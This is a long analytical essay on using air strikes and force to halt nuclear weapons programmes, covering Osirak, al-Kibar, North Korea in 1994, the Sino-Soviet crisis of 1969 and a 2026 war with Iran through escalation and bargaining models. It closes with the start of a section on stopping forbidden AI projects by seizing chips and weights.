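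In early November Iranian officials were reportedly studying mediators' new proposals on the nuclear programme, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). But RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran still refused to send its uranium abroad. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal. A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore inspectors' access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026) reports that Trump said on 1 December his government was no longer seeking an agreement.

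Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said in December that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks. He also said that Iranian experts could rebuild the damaged facilities, according to PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). Almost eighteen months after the first strikes, nobody had secured the uranium or checked how much was left.

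### What bombing can and cannot reach

Bombing worked best against large, fixed plants whose locations the attackers already knew. Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan were declared sites under IAEA safeguards, although Western intelligence had discovered Fordow before Iran declared it. Years of inspections had given outsiders a good idea of what the plants contained. A government that expects an attack may therefore conclude that declaring a plant helps its enemies target it. If it hides its next plant, bombing will be of little use until someone finds it.

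Depth also favours the defender. In the Sandia formula, a bomb's penetration depends on its mass divided by its cross-sectional area. If engineers enlarge a bomb but keep its proportions and speed, that ratio grows only with the cube root of the mass. Doubling the penetration takes a bomb about 20 times as heavy. A scaled-up GBU-57 would weigh some 265 tonnes, far more than any bomber can carry, whereas the defender only has to dig a deeper tunnel. Repeated hits in the same hole can go deeper, but they require more bombs and great accuracy. A nuclear weapon could crush much deeper tunnels, but its fallout might kill large numbers of people, and it would be inconsistent to use one to enforce a ban on nuclear weapons.

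Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, would test these limits. The site lies an estimated 80 to 100 metres deep in granite, and American and Israeli officials say Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges there, according to RFE/RL. Iran declared it to the IAEA as a centrifuge assembly site. In July 2026 Trump said the United States would hit the area "very soon", although the Arms Control Association thought the threat reflected work done before the war rather than anything new. The association expected an attack to need GBU-57s, or smaller bombs aimed at the tunnel entrances.

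When a tunnel is too deep to destroy, the most practical option is to block its entrances. This needs no special bomb and may keep centrifuges or uranium out of use while the rubble remains. Trump relied on this in June 2026, when he said of the uranium that "nobody's getting close to it because it's buried under a mountain." But the defender can clear the rubble or dig a new entrance, so the enforcer has to keep watching, judge what any activity at the entrance means, and be ready to bomb again. It would have to make that judgment now about the vehicles at Isfahan.

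## How much delay air strikes have bought

Blocking a tunnel or destroying a reactor gives an enforcer time, but the programme may recover. As with Stuxnet, nobody can observe what the target would have done without the attack, so estimates of the delay differ. The best evidence comes from Osirak, the Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981, because Iraqi scientists have since described what their government did next and American forces captured many of its records in 2003.

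### What Osirak could have produced

Iraq wanted plutonium, which forms in a reactor when U-238 absorbs neutrons and can replace highly enriched uranium in a bomb. In the mid-1970s it asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused and instead sold it a research reactor that sat in a pool of ordinary water and produced few spare neutrons for making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, still publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

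Estimates of how much plutonium the Osiraq reactor could produce differed by a factor of 25. Dan Reiter collects them in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005). The last column below shows how long the reactor would take at each rate to produce 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
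|---|---|---|
| CIA | about 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | about 2 kg | 4 years |
| French | about 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli | about 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 4 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical. It thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, even if it evaded every inspection.

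It would have been hard for Iraq to make plutonium undetected. To make enough for one bomb, the operators would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site every day, and IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. Making plutonium would also have used more fuel than research, and France could have stopped supplying it. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, objected that Iraq could shut inspectors out on a pretext, as it had for a few months after an Iranian air raid in 1980. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout that episode and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

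His reply is convincing for the years when the French were there. But their agreement ran only until 1989, and in 1990 Iraq began trying to make a bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. If Osirak had been running until then, Iraq might also have had spent fuel containing plutonium.

### The raid

Israel first tried to persuade France not to sell Iraq the Osirak reactor. In April 1979 Israeli agents damaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse, but the project continued. In autumn 1980 Israeli intelligence expected the reactor to start up between July and November 1981, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to attack before then to avoid releasing radioactive material. The head of Israeli military intelligence and other senior figures questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb at all, but Begin overrode them,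 according to former State Department official Bennett Ramberg in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*.

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s carrying 16 bombs destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Unlike Iran's buried plants, the reactor stood above ground, alone and barely protected. Prime Minister Menachem Begin declared afterwards that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy now called the Begin doctrine, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025).

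### The case that the raid bought decisive time

Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and many officials have credited Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on the US National Security Council, argued that even a shorter delay was enough, because it left Saddam without a bomb during the Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped him from ever getting one.

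Tamsett's explanation is that without Osirak, Iraq had to switch from making plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved too difficult for its engineers. France declined to rebuild the reactor. Iraq began planning a secret one in 1985, but by one account it abandoned the plan in 1988, largely because enrichment was taking the resources.

Reiter doubts that Iraq would have started the secret reactor so soon if Osirak had survived. He also points out that Iraqi scientists had not finished designing a weapon by 1991. They were still working on the shaped explosives that compress the core, for example, and a plutonium bomb needs those too. Iraq would therefore probably have lacked a bomb in 1991 even without the raid.

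### Iraq's secret programme

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied Iraq's nuclear programme through interviews. She argues in *Making difficult problem worse* (2010) that before the June 1981 raid Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget devoted to nuclear weapons, whatever Saddam's ambitions. Three months after the raid, it set up a secret programme with all three. Saddam freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist he had imprisoned, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel.

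According to Reiter, Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a tenfold increase in both. These numbers are rough. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, gave the figures Reiter cites on American television in 2003. David Albright, a former inspector and Hamza's former co-author, concluded that Hamza had started to exaggerate. The growth is well established, though, because inspectors found its results after 1991.

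Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm the loss of Osirak while the new work went on elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught Iraq to disguise and disperse its buildings. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) quotes a State Department assessment from ten weeks after the raid, in which analysts judged the setback temporary and thought the attack might have increased Iraq's interest in a bomb.

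By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected Iraq to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994, and Albright estimated it would have enough for two by 1995. Iraq did not get that far because its invasion of Kuwait provoked a war, after which inspectors dismantled the programme.

On Jafar's estimate, Iraq would have had enough uranium for its first bomb 12 or 13 years after the raid on Osirak. The raid delayed an Iraqi bomb only if Iraq would have had enough material for one sooner without it. That seems unlikely, because the government had no organised weapons effort and many foreign technicians worked at the reactor. But Saddam might have started a secret programme anyway, and experience with Osirak would have helped his scientists run a better reactor later.

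In 2010, Braut-Hegghammer wrote that destroying the reactor had caused no delay. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), she called the effects mixed, because the raid set off a weapons programme but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The later judgement is easier to defend, because although she blames the slow progress mainly on bad management and outdated technology, bad management might have delayed an easier route less.

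### Syria's reactor at al-Kibar

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. It was the gas-graphite type that France had refused to sell Iraq. CIA director Michael Hayden said it could have made enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* recounts that Syria bulldozed what was left after the raid, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Nobody has found evidence that Syria tried to rebuild the reactor.

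Amos Yadlin, who flew in the Osirak raid and headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, has argued that neither Iraq nor Syria fully resumed its nuclear programme. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* objects that Iraq expanded its programme after 1981, but accepts his claim about Syria.

Syria was unusual in depending on North Korea for its reactor's design and much of the expertise. Ramberg thinks that bombing can end a programme when the target country lacks the scientists to rebuild. Syria's reactor was also outside IAEA safeguards, so the strike, unlike the Osirak raid, did not reduce what the outside world could see of the programme.

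Secrecy probably helped too. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. President Assad could therefore avoid retaliating without looking weak at home, and rebuilding would have confirmed the accusation. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request that the United States bomb the site because he expected "severe blowback" from an attack without warning or public justification, but few governments condemned Israel after its strike.

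Syria's civil war began in 2011, and the Islamic State later captured the area around al-Kibar. The war cannot explain why Syria did not rebuild the reactor in the first three and a half years after the strike, but it makes the lack of rebuilding since then much weaker evidence of the strike's effect. One case is not enough to show how much each of these causes contributed.

### Comparing the attacks

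In 2007, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps set out to collect every attack on a nuclear programme since 1941, along with cases in which a government seriously considered attacking but held back. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) summarises their findings. They counted a case as an attack if a state authorised force against facilities linked to a weapons programme in order to delay it. Their analysis of consequences covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Most took place during wars, and only Osirak and al-Kibar were struck in peacetime.

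They found that the peacetime strikes caused a modest delay. Wartime attacks caused less, because many bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. Strikes worked better when the target had concentrated its work in one known place and relied on foreign suppliers, who might withdraw after an attack, as France did from Iraq. The most effective strikes came long before the target was close to having a bomb. An enforcer that waits until the threat is imminent has a better legal case but will probably achieve less.

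The sample is too small to support a firm estimate of the success rate. Even if both peacetime strikes count as successes, which is disputed for Osirak, a method with a 22% success rate would succeed twice in a row about one time in 20. The 16 attacks are also not independent, since several hit the same plant. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer counts only three campaigns aimed specifically at nuclear sites rather than as part of a wider war: Norway in 1942–43, Osirak and al-Kibar.

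Comparing states whose nuclear programmes were attacked with states that were spared is also misleading, because attackers choose their targets. Fuhrmann describes how foreign governments considered striking China, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea but held back. All four later built nuclear weapons. Other states had attacked programmes in Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria by 2007, and none of those four is known to have built one. But the United States spared China and North Korea partly because attacking them looked too dangerous, and states that can make an attack dangerous may also be better able to finish a bomb. Among the states that were attacked, Germany and Iraq lost major wars before they could finish theirs.

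Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A government that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding is not worthwhile. One that is close to making its own nuclear fuel might give up or might become more determined. One that can already make it can rebuild fastest, and the attack may settle any argument at home over whether to build a bomb. She offers this as a hypothesis. Syria and Iraq roughly fit the first two descriptions, but the 2025 attacks on Iran are too recent to know whether the third is right.

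### Striking before each rebuilding is complete

An enforcer can attack again if a site is rebuilt. The Allies did this in the Second World War at a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which Germany needed for its reactor experiments. British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs wrecked its equipment in February 1943, but Germany repaired it. American bombers set production back by a few more months that November. When the Germans tried to ship the heavy water to Germany in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

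The Allies always knew where the plant was, but a government that has studied Osirak will rebuild somewhere else and hide it. The enforcer then has to find each new site and destroy it before it produces enough for a bomb. If the enforcer has a chance *r* of doing this in each round, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is *r*^*n*. With *r* at 90%, that is 53% after six rounds and 48% after seven. If each rebuilding takes two years, seven rounds last 14 years. To have a 90% chance of succeeding in all seven, the enforcer would need about a 98.5% chance in each.

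This assumes that *r* stays the same, but the target learns from each strike. If *r* falls from 90% to 80%, 70% and then 60%, the chance of four successes is 30%. Rebuilding may also get faster as engineers gain experience. The target can also run two secret plants at once, so that only one has to survive.

Good intelligence can improve the odds. The formula treats each search as independent, but an enforcer with a spy in the programme's leadership might find every new site until someone catches the spy. If the 90% reflects only uncertainty over whether the enforcer has such a source, and the source lasts, the enforcer's chance of winning all seven rounds is still 90%. Real cases probably fall between these extremes.

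### When delay is enough

An enforcer does not have to succeed in every future confrontation if something else ends the programme first. The target might accept a settlement or change its government, or a technical advance might make the weapon less dangerous, as a vaccine could for a banned pathogen. Ramberg makes the same argument for longer delays, which leave more time for other events to intervene.

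Let *y* be the chance that such an event ends the programme during one rebuilding. If it does not, the enforcer loses when it also fails to find the new site, which has a probability of (1 − *y*)(1 − *r*). Otherwise the contest goes to another round. The enforcer's chance of eventually winning is therefore

*y* / (*y* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *r*))

Suppose rebuilding takes three years and the programme has a 10% chance of ending in any given year. The chance that it ends before rebuilding is finished (*y*) is then about 27%. If the enforcer has a 90% chance of finding each hidden site (*r*), it eventually wins about 79% of the time, although its chance of finding seven sites in a row is less than half. If rebuilding takes only one year, the enforcer's chance of winning falls to 53%, because it has to search more often while it waits for the programme to end.

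The result depends heavily on *y*, which the strikes themselves may change. If an attack convinces the target's leaders that they need a bomb, the yearly chance that the programme ends might fall from 10% to 2%. If rebuilding takes three years, the enforcer would then win only about 38% of the time. Braut-Hegghammer notes that Iraq, Iran and Libya each offered at some point to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States, and warns that strikes can make such bargains harder. A strike could also raise *y*, for instance by persuading a weak government that it will never be allowed to finish.

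She also asks what the enforcer would do with the time it gains. She finds that in Iraq between 1991 and 2003, air strikes were largely ineffective, containment was breaking down and regime change was disastrous. This is too harsh on containment, since Iraq did not rebuild its nuclear programme in those years. But Israel had no such containment to rely on in 1981. After its raid, Iraq worked on a bomb in secret for nine years, until a war that Saddam started for other reasons stopped the work.

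An enforcer that relies on delay therefore needs some idea of what will end the programme, and has to account for the consequences of every further strike. If each strike had a 5% chance of starting a war, seven strikes would have about a 30% chance of starting at least one.

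## When enforcement leads to war

The chance that a strike starts a war depends on how the target and the attacker respond to each other, and it can be much higher than 5%. *Escalation*, the growth of a limited use of force into a wider or more violent conflict, can happen even if neither government wanted a wider war at the start.

### Three routes from a strike to a war

The target of a strike may retaliate because it expects that doing nothing would invite more strikes. Suppose Arden is the target, and a second strike would do it 50 units of harm. Its leaders think a second strike is 80% likely if they do nothing and 30% likely if they hit back. Retaliating then reduces the expected harm from a second strike from 40 units to 15, so it is worthwhile if it brings Arden less than 25 units of harm in other ways. But the attacker can reason the same way about Arden's retaliation, and then neither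 side has an obvious point at which to stop.

The attacker may also widen its aims because the first strike did not end the nuclear program. If the uranium survives, the attacker may next bomb the missiles that protect it, and later try to overthrow the government that keeps rebuilding the program. A government that expects to be overthrown has little reason to limit its retaliation.

Finally, each side may attack because it fears that the other is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar left, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

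The table gives possible payoffs for an enforcer and Arden, with the enforcer's first.

| | Arden waits | Arden strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer waits | 0, 0 | −100, −40 |
| Enforcer strikes | −40, −100 | −70, −70 |

A side should wait if it is sure the other will wait, since 0 is better than −40, and strike if it is sure the other will strike, since −70 is better than −100. If the other side strikes with probability *x*, waiting is worth −100*x* on average and striking is worth −40(1 − *x*) − 70*x*, so striking is better when *x* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

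That threshold depends on how much a side gains by striking first. If both sides keep their missiles in the open, where a surprise attack would destroy most of them, the side that strikes first might lose only 10 instead of 40. The threshold then falls to 25%.

Suppose Arden thinks there is a 10% chance that the enforcer has already decided to attack, which is not enough to make Arden strike. But Arden has just moved its missiles out of their depots for safety. It thinks that an enforcer with no plan to attack has a 20% chance of mistaking this for preparation for an attack and attacking first out of fear. Arden now puts the total chance of an attack at 10% + 90% × 20%, or 28%, which is enough to make it strike first.

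Rivals can reduce this danger by making their forces harder to destroy and by warning each other of exercises. An enforcer cannot easily give warning of a strike on a nuclear plant, because such a strike works best as a surprise. The target also cannot easily tell whether approaching bombers will hit one plant or its whole army.

### The bargaining theory of preventive war

War destroys things that both sides value, so both should usually prefer some settlement to fighting. James Fearon argued in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) that one reason rational governments sometimes fail to reach a settlement is that a state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise not to use that power later. Building on this, Robert Powell showed in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that bargaining can break down when the shift in power is larger than the losses from fighting.

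Suppose the enforcer and Arden disagree over something worth 100 to each, with almost all of that value coming in future years. The enforcer would have an 80% chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 15 from the fighting. On average the enforcer would get 80 − 15 = 65 and Arden 20 − 15 = 5. Both would do better with a settlement that gave the enforcer 70 and Arden 30.

But once Arden has its weapon, the enforcer's chance of winning falls to 30%. Arden could then expect 70 − 15 = 55 from a war and would not settle for less, which leaves the enforcer at most 45. Since that is less than 65, the enforcer attacks now. Arden would gladly promise the enforcer 70 permanently, but the enforcer knows that Arden will want to renegotiate once it is stronger.

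In this example, the enforcer attacks whenever the shift in power is worth more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Here the shift is worth 80 − 30 = 50 and the costs are 15 + 15 = 30. If Arden could hit back hard enough to raise the costs to 30 each, the total would be 60 and the enforcer would not attack. Doubt about whether Arden is building the weapon matters too, as Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in "Known Unknowns" (2014). If there is only an even chance that it is, the expected shift is 25, which is less than the original combined costs of 30.

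In this theory, if inspectors can stop Arden from getting the weapon, power does not shift and Arden's promise no longer matters. But leaders decide whether to fight based on the costs they expect, so a government that underestimates those costs may start a war it would have avoided with better information.

### North Korea in 1994

In May 1994 North Korea began removing about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. It refused to let IAEA inspectors choose samples that could have shown how much plutonium it had already made. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs.

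The US defence secretary, William Perry, had a plan to destroy the site with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. He and Ashton Carter, one of his senior officials, later wrote that they were confident it would work without spreading radioactivity, but that they also expected North Korea to respond by attacking the South. Seoul is about 50 km from the border, and North Korea had thousands of guns and rocket launchers near the front.

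Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas* (1997) gives the estimates that President Clinton received that month. A war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first 90 days, not counting civilians and North Koreans. General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea, thought a full war might kill a million people. Nobody could test these figures, but even a tenth of the deaths Luck feared would have been a terrible loss of life for the sake of stopping one reactor.

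Perry put the strike aside and the United States sought UN sanctions instead. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, so Perry wanted more troops in place before the Security Council voted. On 16 June he offered Clinton a choice of reinforcements, from about 2,000 troops to tens of thousands. But North Korean officers had watched the United States spend months assembling its forces before the 1991 Gulf War, and one had already told an American officer that North Korea would not allow such a build-up. Reinforcements meant to protect South Korea could therefore have led the North to attack first, as in the payoff table.

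During that meeting, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, had agreed to freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay. In October the United States and North Korea signed an agreement under which North Korea would get fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs.

The freeze kept those fuel rods out of weapons for eight years, until the agreement collapsed in late 2002. Eight years compares well with the delay from most air strikes, although North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment during the freeze. The outcome fits the bargaining theory, because war looked very destructive and the freeze slowed the shift in power. It also depended on luck, since Carter was a private citizen whose trip many American officials disliked.

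### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, but five years later it still had few bombs and no way to deliver one to Moscow. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River and killed about 30 of them. Chinese leaders probably meant to deter further Soviet pressure. The Soviet Union responded with a larger attack on the island, and in August its troops destroyed a Chinese unit on another part of the border.

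Five days after that clash, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. In September a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB hinted at such an attack in a London newspaper. The American government indicated that it would not welcome one.

Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders seriously considered a strike or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. The Soviets had good reason to hesitate, because they could not be sure of destroying every Chinese bomb, and a surviving one might have hit a city in the Soviet Far East. They might also have had to fight a long war against the world's most populous country. According to Michael Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), the threats helped bring China into negotiations.

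They also brought both countries closer to accidental war. Chinese leaders feared that the Soviet Union would use the talks as cover for a surprise attack. In October most of them left Beijing, the armed forces dispersed some 940,000 troops, and China put its small nuclear force on alert. If Soviet commanders had read this as preparation for an attack, they would have had a reason to strike first. The talks began on 20 October without an attack, and the crisis eased.

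### The outbreak of the Iran war in 2026

In both of those crises, the stronger state held back. But in 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, although they had bombed its nuclear sites eight months earlier and the United States was again in talks with it. They did so after Iran refused to end all uranium enrichment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026).

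The war began on 28 February. Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of other senior officials. President Trump called for the overthrow of the government and listed four goals: to destroy Iran's missile forces, eliminate its navy, prevent it from ever getting a nuclear weapon, and end its support for armed groups abroad. In June 2025, American forces had attacked only three nuclear sites.

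By April the nuclear programme had become a minor target of the bombing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) notes that the American command published a list of 13 target categories on 6 April that did not include nuclear facilities. The attackers hit some nuclear sites, but they were mainly fighting Iran's armed forces and government.

Iran fired at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf states' airports and energy plants. By 17 March it had aimed more than 900 missiles and 3,000 drones at 13 countries, according to a British government statement in Hansard (2026), the record of Parliament's debates. Iran's threats and attacks stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil and gas. The Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, an ally of Iran, began firing at Israel on 2 March. Israel then invaded southern Lebanon, where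 the fighting reportedly displaced more than a million people.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Iran put pressure on the Gulf states and the oil market because it had limited ability to strike the United States and Israel directly. This pressure also limited the United States' ability to operate in the region. In May the United States began helping ships leave the strait but paused after two days, reportedly because Saudi Arabia would not let it use Saudi territory and airspace.

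### The costs of the war

By 7 April the war had killed 3,636 people in Iran, including 1,701 civilians, according to figures collected by the Congressional Research Service. An American strike on a primary school killed at least 175 people. About 20 Israeli civilians died before the ceasefire. By mid-September, 18 American service members had died and 824 had been wounded.

The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that American operations had cost $38 billion by 1 August. *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives a similar estimate of $34 billion to $42 billion. One analysis found that the United States had used more than half of its most advanced missile interceptors by April, and these would take years to replace. An enforcer with depleted stocks is less able to deal with the next violator.

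The damage to other countries was larger. Oil rose from $72 a barrel on the day before the attack to $118 at the end of March. Michigan Public's *Here's how much the Iran war cost* (2026) reports that Middle Eastern producers had to cut their output by more than 11 million barrels a day. Iranian attacks badly damaged Qatar's gas exports, and the International Monetary Fund lowered its growth forecast for Qatar by almost 16 percentage points. Trump had at first discounted the strait's importance to the United States. If he left these losses out when he decided to attack, he greatly underestimated the war's cost.

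### From the April ceasefire to December

Pakistan mediated a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, which Trump made conditional on the reopening of the strait and later extended indefinitely. Iran let some ships through, then stopped because Israel was still attacking Lebanon. After talks in Islamabad failed, the United States began a naval blockade of Iran's ports on 13 April.

On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that was supposed to end the war. The United States would lift its blockade and allow Iran to export oil, Iran would let ships through the strait, and the two countries would negotiate over the nuclear programme within 60 days. Both governments could sign because the text was vague about the strait's future. Iran thought it had the right to control traffic under the memorandum, and when tankers began to use a route close to Oman, it attacked them. American strikes resumed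 on 26 June and grew much larger on 7 July. The United States restored the blockade a week later.

The fighting has since intensified and eased, but it has not ended. *Trump weighing limited strikes against Iran to curb Hormuz attacks* (Ravid, 2026) quotes an American official who thought Iran periodically needed to be cut down to size. That resembles the strategy of striking each time before the target finishes rebuilding, except that Iran now shoots back. In September, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers after Iran attacked American warships with missiles. The same month, Iran's state news agency described a "new doctrine" under which Iranian forces would act first if they saw signs of an imminent attack. This doctrine makes it more dangerous for the United States to move forces to the region, even to protect ships.

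Talks through Qatar ended without a breakthrough at the start of November. Iranian sources told Reuters that they thought a new American attack was more likely than a deal (Reuters, *Iran says contacts over ending war continue*, 2026). A few days later, Trump said an attack was "highly unlikely" if the talks made progress (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). Iran's foreign minister called the situation "neither war nor peace" and offered to carry out a plan to reopen the strait within two days (Xinhua, *Iranian FM says Tehran ready for talks with U.S*, 2026).

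On 5 December he said the offer still stood. But Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) also quotes an Iranian naval commander who said the strait remained closed. By his count, traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, a drop of about 95%. The American blockade was also still in place.

### Arguments for and against the war

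Trump said on the first day that the aim was to "eliminate imminent threats from the Iranian regime." Israel and the US called their strike "pre-emptive", according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026). Neither had published convincing evidence that Iran was about to attack, so *preventive* is more accurate. Iran denies that it wants a nuclear weapon.

The bargaining theory provides a better argument for the war. Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs, and inspectors could not find out where it was. Earlier fighting had weakened Iran's air defences and its allies, but Iran could rebuild both, so the attackers could expect a later war to be harder. They also did not trust a promise from a government that had hidden nuclear sites before. That government had also just killed thousands of protesters.

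Critics reply that the war did not solve the problem used to justify it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, calls it an "unlawful war of choice". In *Was It Worth It*, Max Boot, a historian who usually favours an active American foreign policy, judged the June memorandum a poor return for the cost. It offered Iran sanctions relief, reconstruction money and a chance to charge tolls in the strait. The memorandum has since collapsed, so Iran has not kept those gains, but the costs have continued to rise.

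The critics have the better case so far. The United States sank most of Iran's conventional navy, but leaked intelligence assessments in May suggested Iran still had about 70% of its missiles. Nobody has recovered the uranium. A former American official cited by the Congressional Research Service thinks Iran will weaken faster than the United States. Inflation in Iran was 84% in August, so he may be right, but a weaker government might still refuse to give up its uranium.

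The attackers have also made their promises harder to believe. Negotiations were under way before both the 2025 and 2026 attacks. An Iranian leader deciding whether to surrender the uranium now has to consider what would prevent a third attack afterwards. Fearon's commitment problem usually concerns the rising state, but here it also applies to the enforcer.

### Strikes that brought little retaliation

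Several attacks on nuclear sites did not lead to a war.

| Attack | Attacker's aim | Response against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Destroy one reactor | None until Iraq fired missiles at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Destroy one reactor | None |
| United States on Iran, June 2025 | Damage three nuclear sites | 14 missiles at one base, with no casualties |
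| United States and Israel on Iran, February 2026 | Destroy much of Iran's armed forces and bring down its government | Months of attacks across the region |

Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981, and Syria could pretend in 2007 that nothing important had happened. Both were also much weaker than Israel. Comparing the two attacks on Iran is more informative, because the target was the same and, if anything, had fewer weapons the second time. In June 2025 Iran reportedly warned Qatar and the United States before it fired at the American base in Qatar, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran*. Trump announced a ceasefire the same day. Iran had shown that it would respond, and the United States could ignore the response.

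The main difference in 2026 was that the attackers threatened the Iranian government's survival, so its leaders could no longer limit the damage by holding back. This is not a full explanation, since Iran had fired heavily at Israel in June 2025 while sparing American troops. The earlier attack may also have changed Iran's reasoning, because Iran had held back against the United States once and the United States had attacked again anyway.

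An enforcer can therefore reduce the risk of war by hitting only the forbidden facility, leaving the target's leaders alone and giving them a way to stop without humiliation. It also has to intend to keep to these limits. A promise of one limited strike is hard to believe if the strike leaves the uranium behind, because both sides can see that the enforcer may need to return.

### When the violator already has nuclear weapons

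No government has tried to disarm a nuclear-armed state by force. American officials considered bombing North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon when the country had at most one or two bombs. North Korea has built dozens since its first nuclear test in 2006, and nobody has attacked them.

To disarm such a state, an enforcer would have to destroy almost all of its weapons at once. Suppose the violator has ten weapons and a surprise attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 30 weapons, it falls to about 21%.

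Suppose also that the violator would certainly use any weapon that survived an attack. An attack then leads, on average, to the use of 5% of the arsenal. If the violator would otherwise use either the whole arsenal or none of it, the attack saves lives only if the chance of the violator using the whole arsenal is above 5%. If the attack destroyed only 80% of the weapons, that chance would have to be above 20%. Deaths from the attack itself raise both thresholds.

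Nuclear weapons do not protect a state from every kind of force. India bombed targets in nuclear-armed Pakistan in May 2025, and the two countries fought for four days before they agreed to stop. Enforcers can also still seize a nuclear-armed state's cargoes and impose sanctions on it. But unless the state agrees to disarm, these measures can only slow the growth of its arsenal or make it more expensive.

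A violator therefore has a strong reason to hurry through the last stage before its first bomb, and an enforcer has an equally strong reason to attack before the bomb is finished, on whatever evidence it has. The enforcer may not be able to tell when that deadline has passed, because a simple uranium bomb does not need a test explosion. If it has lost track of the uranium, it may not learn that the violator has a bomb until after it has attacked.

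## Stopping a forbidden AI project

The United States and China lead in AI, and both have nuclear weapons. A plan to halt forbidden AI projects by force therefore has to cover violators that nobody could safely attack, as well as companies and weaker states. An AI project is also harder to destroy than an enrichment plant, because much of it is information.

### Chips, copies and researchers

A developer needs specialised chips, a lot of electricity and people who know how to train an advanced model. Training produces a set of numbers called *weights*, which anyone with suitable chips can run. An enforcer can seize or bomb the chips, but it cannot get back weights that someone has already copied. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

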